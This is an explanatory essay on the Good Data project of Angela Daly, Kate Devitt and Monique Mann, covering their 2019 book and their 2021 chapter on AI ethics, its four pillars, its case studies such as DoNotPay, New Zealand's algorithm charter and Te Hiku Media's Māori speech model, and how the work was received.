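# The "Good Data" Project of Angela Daly, Kate Devitt and Monique Mann

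## What is the Good Data project and what does it argue?

Good Data is a research project that began at Queensland University of Technology (QUT) in Brisbane, Australia, in 2017. It produced a free book, *Good Data*, in January 2019. The book has twenty chapters, including the introduction, by lawyers, data scientists, sociologists, energy researchers, activists and others. Its editors, Angela Daly, S. Kate Devitt and Monique Mann (2019), argue that scholars have spent years describing what governments and companies do wrong with data, but too little time describing what good practice would look like.

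The editors use "Bad Data" to mean the mass collection of information about people in opaque, unethical and sometimes illegal ways, and the use of that information in discriminatory and unaccountable automated decisions. Datafication, the turning of more and more of social life into data that someone can collect and analyse, underlies these practices. Good Data is the alternative, but the term does not mean clean or accurate data in the statistical sense. A police database could be free of errors and still be Bad Data if officers had built it in secret and used it against one minority.

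### The editors

Daly is a socio-legal scholar of new technology regulation, which means she studies how law works in society as well as its content. According to her Policy Forum profile, before the project she had advised the British communications regulator Ofcom and written books on 3D printing and on private power over online information. She was at QUT when the project started and at the Chinese University of Hong Kong when the book appeared. Mann was a research fellow in QUT's law faculty who worked on police technology, surveillance and policing across borders. Both had campaigned for digital rights in Australia alongside their academic work.

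Kate Devitt is a philosopher and cognitive scientist. Her work at QUT in 2017 and 2018 included a tool that let cotton growers compare strategies against herbicide-resistant weeds, according to QUT's profile of her. In 2018 she joined Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, the research arm of the defence department, to study the social and ethical side of robotics.

All three have since changed jobs. Daly is now Professor of Law at the University of Newcastle in Australia and a visiting professor at Warwick, according to the Open Rights Group's profile of Daly. Mann is a senior lecturer in criminology at Victoria University of Wellington, according to Internet Policy Review's profile of Mann. In 2026 the Australian government chose Devitt, who now uses the name Kate Conroy, to lead its new AI Safety Institute, Daily Nous reported in *Philosopher to Head Australian Government's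 AI Safety Institute*.

### From a workshop to a book

The editors write of "frustration and depression" after years of criticising Bad Data, much of it Australian. Australia has no enforceable constitutional right to privacy, so citizens cannot ask a court to strike down a government data scheme on that ground. The editors also charge the government with "digital colonialism" against Indigenous peoples, refugees and other marginalised groups. In one chapter, for example, Raymond Lovett and five other Indigenous scholars describe a national group that advised Australia's health ministers on Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander health data. The group was ended in a 2017 review of committees, and no national body took over its work.

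Late that year the editors held a workshop funded by QUT's law faculty. Attendance was limited to invited guests, who came from several disciplines and included people who had created or used data practices that seemed worth copying. A public event followed in the evening. The editors then put out an open call for the book, so that people they did not know could contribute.

The project's first aims were more practical than the book turned out to be. In *Imagining 'Good' Data*, a May 2018 blog post for the project, Anna Carlson said its purpose was to develop policy recommendations and software design standards. She expected the book late that year. It came out in January 2019, a little over a year after the workshop, and was launched in Amsterdam, where its publisher, the Institute of Network Cultures, is based. By then the editors described their objective as starting a conversation.

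The editors also wanted the book to be an example of Good Data. They thought that too many texts on the subject were behind paywalls and that academic publishing was slow, so they chose a publisher that would put the book online quickly and for free. They asked for short chapters that non-specialists could follow, and let each author choose between peer review by outside specialists and review by the editors alone.

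That last choice was meant for contributors from outside universities, and there is a good case for it. An activist who has run a campaign with home-made sensors may know things that no academic knows, but may lack both the time and the training to get a paper past two anonymous referees. However, readers can't assume that an outside specialist has checked a chapter just because it is in the book. This hardly matters for a manifesto, since readers can judge a proposal for themselves, but it matters more for a claim about how a statistical model performs or what a statute requires. Editors who are building a movement around an idea are also unlikely to be its harshest readers, and an outside referee might have asked some contributors what the word "good" added to their argument.

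### The argument of the introduction

The editors begin by acknowledging that earlier work on Bad Data, including their own, offered only criticism and no alternative. This is a real gap, because a hospital that reads ten articles on the misuse of patient records will know several things to avoid, but not how to keep the records it still needs.

Daly, Devitt and Mann then argue that if digitisation and data are inevitable, people have to say what kind of digitised world they want. Daly made the same point in *Introducing... Good Data*, her message announcing the book, where she said that people need neither accept the present "Bad Data dystopia" nor give up digital technology altogether.

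The editors do not argue for the "if". Carlson's first post comes closer, pointing out that access to digital technology is increasingly a condition of getting work, keeping up friendships and finding things out. That makes refusal hard for an individual, but it does not make datafication inevitable for a society, because a parliament can ban a practice that no single citizen can escape. The editors seem partly aware of this, since they ask who should take part in "radical data resistance and erasure", and when. In summarising a chapter on smart homes, they also allow that the best data at home may not be smart at all. Good Data therefore leaves room for refusal, despite what the "if" suggests, and the project would be weaker if it did not.

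The editors chose a new name because they consider two existing ones, data ethics and data justice, potentially too narrow. They argue that discussions under either name may leave out politics, history, culture and economics. Data ethics, in their view, can reduce the discussion to philosophical questions, or to "inserting" ethics into a technical system whose purpose nobody examines. Data justice is a field of research that judges data practices by their effects on social justice, and not only on privacy. The editors cite the Data Justice Lab at Cardiff University and the scholar Linnet Taylor, who bases data justice on three considerations: whether people are visible or invisible in data, whether they can engage with technology or stay out of it, and whether they are safe from discrimination.

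The complaint fits some data ethics but not data justice as the editors themselves describe it, since a field that asks who is visible to the state and who can opt out is already political. The editors do not hold to the complaint either. One of the book's five parts is titled "Good Data and Justice", and they say its chapters contribute to data justice and extend it. Near the end of the introduction, they suggest that it may be more fruitful to shift the focus from privacy to data ethics, human rights and social justice, and say the book has tried to do this. The new name therefore differs more in tone and openness than in content. Under it, contributors may bring proposals as well as grievances, and they need not belong to an existing field.

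The editors write that, although they work as socio-legal researchers in law faculties, they do not think that law is the solution. They see some promise in Article 25 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, which obliges organisations to build data protection into their systems from the start and make it the default setting. But they doubt that engineers can translate such a duty into code, and they cite Bert-Jaap Koops and Ronald Leenes's article "Privacy regulation cannot be hardcoded". A program can delete a file after thirty days, for example, but someone has to judge whether the purpose requires keeping it that long. The editors think that writing rights and values into technology matters but is not enough on its own.

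The editors also ask how to educate designers and engineers, how to work with them, and how to encourage them to protest. There were recent examples of such protest in 2018, when Amazon employees demanded that the company cut its ties with the US immigration enforcement agency and Google employees published a letter against Project Dragonfly, a search engine the company was planning for China. The editors argue that scholars who harvest social media posts benefit from the platforms' conduct and share responsibility for it. They say these scholars should aim to do good, not just follow the usual rule of doing no harm.

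### Why the editors left "good" undefined

In their call for papers, the editors were "deliberately agnostic" about what "good" means. They wanted contributions from many disciplines and cultures, and feared that a definition from Western philosophy, the tradition they place themselves in, would exclude some of them. To illustrate the range of possible approaches, they ask how a utilitarian or a Rawlsian would design a smart city, and whether rules for the data of self-driving cars could serve a Marxist programme. They also ask how app developers should take account of a feminist ethics of care, which puts relationships and responsibilities ahead of the individual.

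These are good questions, but a problem arises when two of them have different answers. Suppose a city can cut everyone's journey by five minutes by installing cameras that will also lead to more police stops in one poor district. A utilitarian, who adds up gains and losses across the whole population, may well approve. A follower of John Rawls, the American philosopher who judged social institutions by how the worst-off fare under them, would probably object. Both are proposing Good Data as the introduction defines it, and the introduction gives a city council no way to choose between them.

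The word has somewhat more content than "agnostic" suggests. The editors want to promote principles including due process, autonomy, freedom from discrimination and environmental sustainability. They also say that underrepresented and disempowered voices should have priority over dominant ways of thinking. In the case of the cameras, the council would therefore consult the poor district first. But this rule covers only whom to hear, so it doesn't settle what to do when residents disagree, as when shopkeepers want the cameras and their teenage sons do not.

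One can defend the editors on the grounds that people often agree on what is bad long before they agree on what is good, and that a first collection should gather proposals before anyone sorts them. This seems right for a call for papers, but less satisfactory as a final position. The three editors went further in a later chapter, *AI Ethics Needs Good Data* (2021), which sets out the moral and political commitments behind the term.

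### Carlson's three posts

Some of the project's early thinking is more specific than the introduction. Carlson, who assisted the editors at the start, wrote three posts in 2018 for Big Data from the South, a blog of the DATACTIVE research group at the University of Amsterdam. In the first, she blames the "murky processes" by which companies collect, combine and sell data, rather than the data themselves. After paying online for a hostel bed, she almost immediately saw advertisements from rival lodging sites and did not know who had passed on what. She also insists that data are physical. Digital devices depend on exploited labour and use a great deal of energy. The damage falls mostly on poorer countries in the Global South, while the money goes to the North.

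Her second post, *Digital Utopianism and Decentralisation*, applies this to a popular answer to Bad Data, which is to remove central ownership of data. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers share and continually check, so that no single body controls it. Carlson objects to the amount of electricity this uses. She quotes an estimate by the journalist Christopher Malmo that, at the prices of the time, Bitcoin miners, whose computers compete to solve puzzles for a reward in the currency, could profitably use more than 24 terawatt-hours a year, about as much as Nigeria with its 186 million people. She also criticises Bail Bloc, an app that used a computer's "unused" processing power to mine a cryptocurrency and gave the proceeds to a bail fund in the Bronx. Carlson replies that the power was not really unused, because the computer used a lot of electricity to earn a little money, and that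 it would have been simpler to send the fund a donation.

Malmo inferred the figure from the price of Bitcoin rather than measuring it. It counts against mining more than against decentralisation, since people can share control of data without mining. Carlson's conclusion allows for that. She asks on what terms people decentralise data and who bears the burden, rather than whether decentralised data are good.

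The third post, which Carlson also titled *Good Data*, turns to colonial history. Governments counted Indigenous peoples to administer them, and chose categories that suited the administrators. She contrasts this with Indigenous Data Sovereignty, the right of Indigenous peoples to decide how others collect and use data about them. Her best example is the Yawuru, the traditional owners of the land around Broome in Western Australia. They surveyed every Indigenous person and dwelling in the town, devised a measure of wellbeing based on their own understanding of it, mapped places that mattered to them and planned an archive that would follow Yawuru law. They ended up with more data about themselves than before, and with control over it. This is a more persuasive picture of Good Data than anything in the introduction, because it shows a community deciding for itself what "good" means and then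 building the tools to match.

### Gaps the editors admit

The editors acknowledge that the book has contributions from five continents but none from Africa, and that every chapter is in English. They call themselves academics of the "Global North-in-South", meaning people in a rich country in the southern hemisphere, and concede that the book leans towards the North. There are case studies from Colombia and Turkey, but most of the other chapters with a clear setting deal with Australia, Europe or North America. The gap is serious for a project meant to put marginalised voices first, and the editors themselves point to India, which has a disputed biometric database of its whole population, and to Indonesia and Nigeria, where very many people are already online.

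They propose that scholars in richer countries pay for translation and help colleagues elsewhere get access to academic databases. However, Daly and colleagues released *Good Data* under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy it free of charge but forbids them to publish adaptations, including translations. A reader in Lagos or Jakarta can download the book but would need permission to publish it in Yoruba or Indonesian.

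The editors also admit that the book covers little of the technical side of data, and they want more work on specific fields such as health, agriculture and education. Some contributors offer tools and lists of principles, but the book does not include the software design standards that Carlson had announced in May 2018. The introduction ends with open questions about how to build and reward Good Data in practice.

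## Why do Daly and her co-authors say that AI ethics needs good data?

In their 2021 chapter, Daly and colleagues mainly propose replacing "ethics" with Good Data as the frame for judging AI. Someone using the new frame would ask who owns a system, who profits from it and how much control it leaves to the people whose data it uses. They think that AI ethics mostly ignores these questions of political economy. An engineer would probably take the chapter's title to be about training data, the examples from which a model learns, and whether they are accurate and representative. Daly and colleagues agree that the quality of an AI system's output depends on its data, but they spend only a few lines on this.

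In the longer abstract of the preprint, Daly and her co-authors call their way of evaluating AI "different (but complementary)". They do not want engineers to stop testing for bias or protecting privacy.

### The case against AI ethics

By 2021 governments, technology companies and even religious institutions had published lists of principles for AI. Daly and her co-authors first object that these lists repeat the same few values. They rely on Thilo Hagendorff, who compared such documents and found that accountability, privacy and fairness kept recurring. Hagendorff argues that these values recur because they are among the easiest to express in mathematics, so developers can treat them as technical problems. A bank can measure whether its loan model turns down women more often than men with the same income, but it can't use a formula to decide whether it should be selling those loans at all.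 Hagendorff also found that many documents left out uses that should be off limits, the political abuse of AI, and AI's hidden social and environmental harms.

The omissions matter more than the repetition, which is a weak criticism on its own because human rights treaties also repeat one another and few people count that against them.

Daly and her co-authors then object that most of the principles are not binding. They cite Ben Wagner's worry that ethics offers companies an easy alternative to regulation, which critics call ethics washing. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) explains that ethics washing draws attention to individual engineers and technical dilemmas and away from questions about power and profit. Daly and her co-authors give examples including Google, which dissolved its ethics board about a week after setting it up, and the European Union's expert group on AI, where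 industry lobbying seems to have affected the final text. They add that rich organisations are best able to provide the time and staff that ethical frameworks require, and may even profit from the frameworks.

This objection was fair in 2021 but is now dated in Europe, where companies that sell general-purpose AI models can no longer treat every rule about them as optional. The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026) that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

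Daly and her co-authors had already argued, however, that a rule is not good just because it is binding. Their example is the executive order on American leadership in AI that President Trump signed in 2019. It bound federal agencies, and its five principles included protecting civil liberties and privacy. The US government then told those agencies to reduce regulatory barriers to AI, so the force of law served deregulation. They warn against "law washing", where the binding force of law does not in itself prevent unethical uses of AI.

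The example shows that a binding rule can have bad content, which few lawyers would deny. Washing suggests a respectable surface over something worse, but an order with "American leadership" in its title hardly hides its aim, so it is less clear that anyone was fooled. The definition is also too wide, because no law prevents every abuse by itself. The warning is useful when applied to the European rules, though, because a provider that satisfies the Commission still owns the model, decides what to build next and keeps the profits.

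Most importantly, Daly and her co-authors want any judgement of AI to consider the organisation behind a system and who holds power. Suppose a welfare office uses a model to find people who have been overpaid. The model is accurate, treats ethnic groups alike, explains each result and keeps its records secure. The office then uses it to recover money from families who cannot afford food. In their view, the model could pass most ethics checklists while the office acted unjustly, because the checklists cover the information system and not the institution that runs it.

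The people who apply AI ethics principles are often developers, who can change the model but not the welfare policy. A defender of AI ethics could rightly reply that "fairness" and "accountability" apply to welfare offices as much as to software, but this wouldn't change who gets to ask the wider question.

### Giving up the word "ethics"

The chapter cites the legal scholar Elettra Bietti, who warned against going too far in this direction. In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), Bietti argued that people had turned "ethics" into a weapon in support of self-regulation and hands-off government. A later version of the article defines "ethics bashing" as the parallel tendency to trivialise ethics and moral philosophy. Bietti sees moral philosophy as a way of comparing policies, including strict laws, and of setting them in their political and economic context, not as a case for self-regulation.

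Daly and colleagues accept much of this. They write that critics should not reject ethics altogether, and that ethics in the general sense can contribute a good deal. But they decline to reclaim the word "ethics", because they think the AI debates have tarnished it.

This concession goes further than it needs to. If critics drop the word "ethics", companies can go on using it however they like, and a nurse who objects to a hospital's new software loses the plainest term for the complaint. Daly and her co-authors need the word too, since they describe AI that communities control, and that advances those communities' rights and interests, as the gold standard of "genuinely ethical AI". Others have kept both the word and the criticism. Writing as interim director of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, Harcourt (2026) argues in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* that a serious ethical response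 must challenge superficial labels and also recognise that criticising AI can hide our own responsibility for the values these systems embody.

### Some morals for everyone, others for some

The editors left "good" undefined in 2019, but in the chapter they adopt what they call a hybrid moral theory, on which some moral facts may be objective, and so hold for everybody, while others are relative to a culture. Their examples of possible objective facts are tolerance and openness. They give no example of a relative one, but one might be how to treat photographs of the dead, which many Aboriginal communities avoid showing and many other families hang on the wall. A designer of a digital archive would then follow local custom on the photographs but could not refuse to hear a group's views about the archive.

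The theory lets the authors respect cultural differences without approving of everything a culture does. It also commits them to shared standards, to judging each case on its merits and to seeking out people whom others have ignored. They are cautious about whether moral facts exist, adding "should they exist" when they mention them.

However, tolerance and openness do not justify everything the authors base on them. Suppose the leaders of a community decide how to use its health records and exclude women from the meeting. Respect for the community's own idea of the good suggests that outsiders should not interfere, while the duty to consult the unheard suggests that they should ask the women. To say that the women are entitled to a vote, the authors would also need equality on their objective list, and much of the rest of the chapter seems to assume that it is there.

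### The four pillars

The authors rest Good Data on community, rights, usability and politics, which they draw from the chapters of the 2019 book.

Community requires that people, individually and together, can access, control and use their data. The people the data describe should direct how the data are collected and used, and communities should build AI that helps them take part in decisions. Daly and her co-authors say that ethics initiatives usually lack this element, both in their content and in how elites write them.

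The rights pillar covers people, animals, plants and the rest of the natural world, so Daly and her co-authors want developers to include the environmental cost of AI in the price of a system rather than leave it to others. They admit that the language of rights has limits, and that individuals may be unable to control all of their personal data now in circulation.

They also admit that a community's priorities may conflict with the wishes of one of its members, but they give no rule for resolving this. Suppose a village of two hundred people collects health data to prove that a factory is poisoning its water, and one sick resident refuses to be included because her neighbours would recognise her. Under the community pillar the village should prevail, but under the rights pillar she should. Judging the case on its merits is sensible advice, but if the village council is the judge, it is also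 a party to the dispute. Daly and her co-authors could have let each person withhold data that identify them and left the community to decide about the rest. That would settle many cases, but not this one if leaving out her data ruins the evidence.

Usable data are fit for their purpose, consensual, fair and transparent. Usability also covers relationships, since members of a household may want to limit each other's access to their data. Data should be open and published, with reasonable exceptions, and communities should not have to depend on outside experts to keep their systems running. Open publication is in tension with community control, because a group that publishes its data can no longer decide who uses them. For many Indigenous groups, the "reasonable exceptions" might cover most of their data.

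Under the fourth pillar, politics, data must reveal and challenge the existing political and economic order. This pillar includes strong security, online anonymity and encryption, and it allows for "good enough data", which citizens or activists have gathered without meeting official standards. Daly and her co-authors say that this pillar comes from the other three. Roughly, community determines who should control a system, rights determine what it should protect, and usability ensures that its owners can run it. A group with all three can put pressure on those in power.

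But a community can satisfy the first three pillars, at least for its own members, while strengthening the order that the fourth, politics, is supposed to challenge. A rich suburb, for example, could own its security cameras, respect its residents' rights, maintain the software itself and use the footage to keep poorer people out. The politics pillar therefore needs its own commitment to the people with the least power. Daly and her co-authors hold that commitment throughout the chapter, but it would be clearer to state it as a premise than to derive it.

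They present the pillars as an alternative to "yet more ethics principles", but the pillars have no more legal force than the lists of principles the authors criticise. The usability pillar restates fairness and transparency, and the authors concede that existing frameworks largely match it. The community and politics pillars do add something new, because they concern who should decide, which a developer cannot settle by adjusting a model.

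Another problem is that Daly and her co-authors describe their aim as "supererogatory", a philosopher's term for what is good to do but goes beyond duty. Giving money to a stranger is usually supererogatory, while returning a stolen wallet is a duty. If communities have a right to control their data, then companies likewise have a duty to hand over control, and calling this supererogatory gives them an excuse not to.

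### From "best" to "better" data

The authors doubt that the best outcome is possible under present conditions, and suggest that it may require replacing neoliberal capitalism. For now they settle for seeking "better" data through four tools that the American lawyer Lawrence Lessig described in 1999: law, the design of technology, social norms and markets. To reduce speeding, for instance, a city can fine drivers, build speed bumps, run a campaign to make speeding shameful or let insurers charge fast drivers more.

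As in 2019, Daly and her co-authors want to use both law and design for data but trust neither alone. They add that attempts to remove bias in code can have unintended effects and distract from the causes of the bias. They would change norms through schools, professional qualifications and workers who resist bad practices. As a market example, they give Fairphone, a company that tries to make phones ethically, and they also look to corporate social responsibility. Corporate social responsibility is an odd suggestion in a chapter about ethics washing, since it consists largely of voluntary promises by companies.

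Daly and her co-authors would also ask whether a system should exist before anyone builds it. This is their most useful remedy, because a bias test comes only after someone has decided to build the system. A school choosing between two face-recognition systems for its canteen may pick the more accurate one and never consider letting pupils give their names. But the authors do not say who could stop the purchase. If parents can only comment, the school may still buy the cameras after consulting them.

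### DoNotPay

The chapter's main example of AI for social good is DoNotPay, a service that wrote letters contesting parking fines. The authors thought it would most help people who lacked the money to pay or the education to argue their case in writing. They added that such projects are "ad hoc" and have no process of consultation and oversight to make sure they serve the most vulnerable.

The second remark turned out to be more accurate. In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, charged DoNotPay with deceiving customers by advertising "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the complaint, the company had not tested whether its legal documents and advice matched a human lawyer's, or employed lawyers to check them. In January 2025 the commissioners voted 5-0 to approve a final order requiring the company to pay $193,000, notify people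 who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and stop comparing its service to a real lawyer without evidence.

The charges concerned the company's wider legal service, so they do not show that the parking letters failed. The authors could not have known in 2021 what the FTC would later allege, but they could have applied their own pillars. DoNotPay was a private business that no community controlled, and the chapter gives no evidence that it had been tested and found fit for purpose. The FTC also used ordinary consumer law, which is not specific to AI, to hold the company to account.

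### New Zealand's algorithm charter

The authors also saw promise in a draft charter for the New Zealand government's use of algorithms. The draft proposed embedding a "Te Ao Māori perspective", one rooted in the Māori world, in the way agencies developed or bought algorithms. It was out of date when the chapter appeared in September 2021, because the government had published the final version in July 2020.

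Officials had received 34 written submissions on the draft. Half of the public submissions supported the Māori clause but wanted it to go further and be clearer, according to the New Zealand Government's *Developing the Charter*. The Māori Data Sovereignty network Te Mana Raraunga, in its *Submission on the Algorithm charter* (2020), saw a "critical need" to uphold Māori rights and interests in the government's use of algorithms. Some submitters asked for an independent monitoring body, but officials preferred to leave responsibility with the head of each agency.

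The New Zealand Government's *Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand* (2020) ties the Māori perspective to the principles of the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between the British Crown and Māori chiefs. This is firmer than the wording Daly and her co-authors quoted, but the charter also states that it "cannot fully address" Māori Data Sovereignty, the idea that had attracted them. Agencies choose whether to sign. Those that do must apply the charter to high-risk algorithms but have more freedom with the rest.

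After the charter's first year, the consultancy Taylor Fry interviewed agencies and experts for the New Zealand Government's *Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand Year 1 Review* (2021). The charter had 27 signatories and almost universal support, and most signatories had changed some practices partly because of it. But many signatories did not know how to apply the Māori clause to specific cases. Few experts could advise them, and agencies kept calling on the same people.

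Progress since then has been slow. In *The Algorithm Charter has yet to develop into the world-class framework* (2026), johnielb, a master's researcher at Victoria University of Wellington, sorted the review's suggestions into seven groups and found that only two were complete. No agency had published an assessment made with the government's December 2023 impact toolkit. The government's newer AI guide is also voluntary, and Cabinet has decided against making it law, according to the University of Auckland's *Deploying AI could cost more than employing people* (2026). New Zealand therefore fits Daly and her co-authors' complaint about principles without force better than their hope for something different.

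### Can communities build their own AI?

The chapter's proposals would be hard for communities to carry out, because they would need their own data, storage, software and data scientists. Daly and her co-authors also write that current economic structures would certainly not allow genuinely ethical AI. Even so, one Māori organisation has come quite close to what they describe.

Te Hiku Media is a radio station in Kaitāia, in the far north of New Zealand, that belongs collectively to five iwi, or tribes. It has recorded Māori speakers since 1990 and wanted a system to transcribe its archive. It trained the first version on nearly 400 hours of labelled speech, which it gathered through a community campaign. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) reports that the station had about 5,000 hours by 2024. The system's word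 error rate fell from 27% to 10%. This rate is the number of words the system gets wrong, omits or adds, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. Eleven people worked on the data science project, and nine of them were Indigenous.

The station had good reason to measure this on its own test set, though that practice usually deserves some suspicion. In *Fit for our purpose, not yours*, Duncan, Leoni and colleagues examined the Māori part of FLEURS, a widely used speech benchmark. They found translated Wikipedia sentences with basic grammatical errors, read by what seemed to be only four speakers, two of whom pronounced Māori poorly. Te Hiku's test set includes native speakers born before 1930, younger speakers and people who switch between Māori and English.

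Community control also affected what the station released. One new version of its model had a lower error rate but made mistakes with the local dialect, in which speakers often pronounce "wh" as "h". It turned "whakamua", meaning forward, into "haka mua", which makes no sense. The language specialists held the model back, though a company that looked only at the error rate would probably have released it. The team suspected that the 930 hours of English recordings it had added caused the problem, and fixed it with about 90 hours of Māori speech from around the country and over 500 hours of synthetic speech mixing the two languages.

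This is good evidence that a community can build useful AI under current conditions, and the authors were too pessimistic about that. But Te Hiku's circumstances were unusual. It had three decades of recordings, and the government agreed to fund its language technology project for seven years from 2020, according to the public broadcaster RNZ. The station built its first model with software from Mozilla and a later one with tools from the chipmaker NVIDIA, so it still relies on outsiders for part of its technology. The later model has 120 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), compared with 1,550 million in OpenAI's Whisper speech model. A small model is enough to transcribe two languages, but Te Hiku's success does not show that a tribe could build a general-purpose chatbot.

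According to Harley's *Teaching the machines to speak* (2025), Te Hiku wants to help other small language communities, including Hawaiian and Samoan speakers, build tools while keeping control of their data. Its chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, also hopes for a network of small Indigenous-owned computing centres running on renewable energy. These would reduce the need for expensive cloud services, though the communities would still have to buy the chips.

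## How were the book and its argument about AI received?

The book and the AI chapter have had readers but very little published criticism. There is no known full scholarly review of the 2019 book, and the only substantial response to it discusses a single chapter. A review of the collection containing the AI chapter gives the chapter two sentences. The 2019 book should not be confused with Sam Gilbert's *Good Data* (2021), which Eden dismissed as "Rubbish" in *Book Review* and which defends commercial uses of personal data.

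### Launch, notices and numbers

About 150 people came to the launch in Amsterdam on 24 January 2019, according to QUT Crime and Justice Research Centre's *Book: Good Data* (2019). Mann, a member of that centre, introduced the book, and a panel of contributors discussed their chapters. The publisher also ran blog posts with contributors' summaries of their work and the editors' list of fifteen principles of Good Data. The list was an odd addition because the editors had left "good" undefined, and two years later they complained about "yet more ethics principles".

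Other sites publicised the book without commenting on it. The Living Library, an online digest of work on governance, posted the opening of Mann, Devitt and Daly's introduction, *What Is (in) Good Data?*, and later the abstract of the AI chapter. APO, an Australian policy library, listed the book and offered it for download.

By the end of April 2026, the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences had counted 2,590 downloads of the book from its research pages. That is about 30 a month if the count began at publication. The real total must be higher, because the publisher's website, APO and QUT's repository also have copies, and the licence lets readers pass the file on.

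The University of Dundee's page for the AI chapter by Daly and colleagues showed 214 downloads and seven Scopus citations in early March 2026. Scopus, a large database of academic publications, leaves out many books and reports, and the download count excludes the free preprint and the publisher's own edition. Even if the true number of citations is several times higher, it is small for a chapter that had been out for four and a half years in a field as crowded as AI ethics.

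The download and citation counts are weak evidence of influence. A student who downloads all 370 pages may read only ten, and a citation may come from a footnote that lists many critics of AI ethics.

### A response about schools

*'Good Data': a data practitioner perspective* (Data Smart Schools, 2019), the one substantial response to the book, appeared in February 2019, within weeks of the launch. It discusses the chapter by Claire Trenham and Adam Steer, two Australians who manage very large scientific datasets. Their manifesto lists what makes data good, including a well-defined purpose and respect for people and the natural world.

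The post's unnamed author applied the list to school data and found it useful. The author liked that Trenham and Steer ask how people *should* use data rather than how they *could*, since this treats the use of data as a choice. Schools can still consider other arrangements, even though their data systems may seem inescapable. The author also noted that many school datasets are neither timely nor well documented. A teacher might, for instance, receive reading scores in March, after setting the year's groups, with no note of which pupils missed the test.

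The author repeated Trenham and Steer's caution that no dataset will meet every criterion, and that some criteria may be logically impossible for some kinds of data. For example, the manifesto asks that people be able to opt out of datasets containing their personal data, but an attendance register would be much less useful if truants could remove themselves from it.

At the end of the post, the author reduces the manifesto to consistency (data providers use the same names for the same things), accessibility (people can get at the data) and provenance (it is clear where the data came from). This summary leaves out pupils' rights, although the author discussed opting in and the right to be forgotten a few lines earlier. A school could meet all three criteria while logging every pupil's trips to the toilet, if it labelled the columns consistently, opened the file to all staff and recorded the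 source of each entry. The post is decent evidence that teachers could use the manifesto, but it also shows how easily "Good Data" can come to mean only well-kept data, which the editors wanted to avoid.

### Zhu's review of the AI collection

The AI chapter appeared in *AI for Everyone?*, a collection edited by Pieter Verdegem. Zhu (2022) reviewed the whole collection for the *International Journal of Communication*. She writes that the Good Data approach tries to draw clearer boundaries around AI ethics and governance. She calls it "politically progressive" and says it puts the values and interests of marginalised communities ahead of those of governments and large digital companies.

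Zhu is right about whose side the authors take, but she makes the chapter sound more conventional than it is. She describes it as a contribution to negotiating the ethical principles of data use, but the authors wanted to move away from lists of principles and from the word "ethics". She does not say whether the approach works. She gives the most space to Benedetta Brevini's study of European AI policy, one of the five chapters in that part of the collection.

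Her main criticism is that the collection as a whole has a "lack of theorization on AI ethics and governance", which limits the analysis of its otherwise rich case studies. She asks for an alternative conceptual framework. This criticism hardly applies to Daly, Devitt and Mann, who promise "a conceptual analysis of Good Data" and deliver one in their moral theory and four pillars. If anything, their chapter needed more case studies.

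Zhu also wants a framework for regulating "cultural spaces", which reflects her interest in media policy but was never the chapter's aim. She has a better point when she asks for more on the mechanisms of regulation and control, since the authors offer plenty of theory about what makes data good but much less about who may enforce it.

### Later work

At least seven publications cite the AI chapter, but none found so far develops the four pillars or disputes them at length. Other works address related questions. The closest is *Economies of Virtue* (2022), a collection of essays on AI ethics edited by Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues, including Mann. Daly contributed "Everyday AI Ethics", about facial recognition, and Mann co-wrote "Ecocide Isn't Ethical", about capitalism and the environment.

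Both authors were publishing under the word "ethics" a year after they had declined to reclaim it. This doesn't necessarily mean they had changed their position, since people can use a word to attack what others do in its name.

*Governing artificial intelligence means governing data* offers ways to test whether an approach to governing AI will redistribute power, engage with public concerns and create "a plural politics of AI". Daly and her co-authors have much the same aims. However, the paper's subtitle describes its approach as data justice, a term the editors considered potentially too narrow in 2019. Other scholars evidently still consider it broad enough to cover questions of power.

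People who work with data have also had trouble with the word "good". Beresford, Muis and colleagues describe several groups of them in *Practitioner Interventions in Data Power*, a chapter of Jarke and Bates's *Dialogues in Data Power* (2024). Hadley Beresford spoke to data scientists in the British public sector, many of whom wanted to build good algorithms that did not discriminate. But politics and law largely determined what "good" could mean in their jobs, and the citizens they served had different ideas of it. Susan Oman, whose research aims to intervene in bad data practices, was left asking "what a good data practice even is".

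These researchers' findings are relevant to the Good Data project, although they were not reviewing it. The four pillars would help a data scientist with a deadline more than the 2019 book's open definition, because the pillars at least include the question of who controls the data, though the answer will usually be the department that employs her.

### Should critics offer a positive vision?

The project assumes that critics of surveillance should say what they want instead. Not everyone in the field accepts this. Susser's essay *Data and the Good?* (2022) defends the assumption well, though it does not mention the book.

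Susser observes that scholars of privacy and surveillance have documented the harms of data-driven technology for decades, but have seldom described what a good data-driven society would be like. They speak of the costs of surveillance, which implies that it also has benefits, but leave the technology industry to say what those benefits are. The industry offers more engaging social media, more relevant advertisements and more gig-economy services. Critics who accept those goals can at best achieve "Silicon Valley's vision—minus some of the harm".

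This is very close to what the editors had written three years earlier. Susser lists scholars who have begun to offer alternatives, including more democratic data relations, "platform socialism" and a "participatory surveillance" in which people openly negotiate the risks and benefits. The list omits the Good Data book, although it had been free online since 2019, and this omission is a better indication of the book's reach than the download figures are.

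Susser also explains why so many critics avoid prescribing what is good. Liberal legal scholars think that people should pursue the good life as they understand it, and that the law should settle conflicts between their ideas neutrally. American scholars in particular tend to leave the design of new technology to the market. Among more radical scholars, some read Michel Foucault, the French theorist of power, as an opponent of such prescription, and others fear that a vision of the good will covertly reintroduce racist or colonial values.

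The liberal worry about telling people how to live is a weak objection to Good Data. For example, a law that lets tenants see and correct the scores landlords hold on them does not impose a way of life. Most of what Daly and her co-authors want is similar, because it concerns who controls data and who bears the harm. The worry is a stronger objection to the 2019 book's suggestion that the best data at home may not be smart, which some people who like their smart speakers would dispute.

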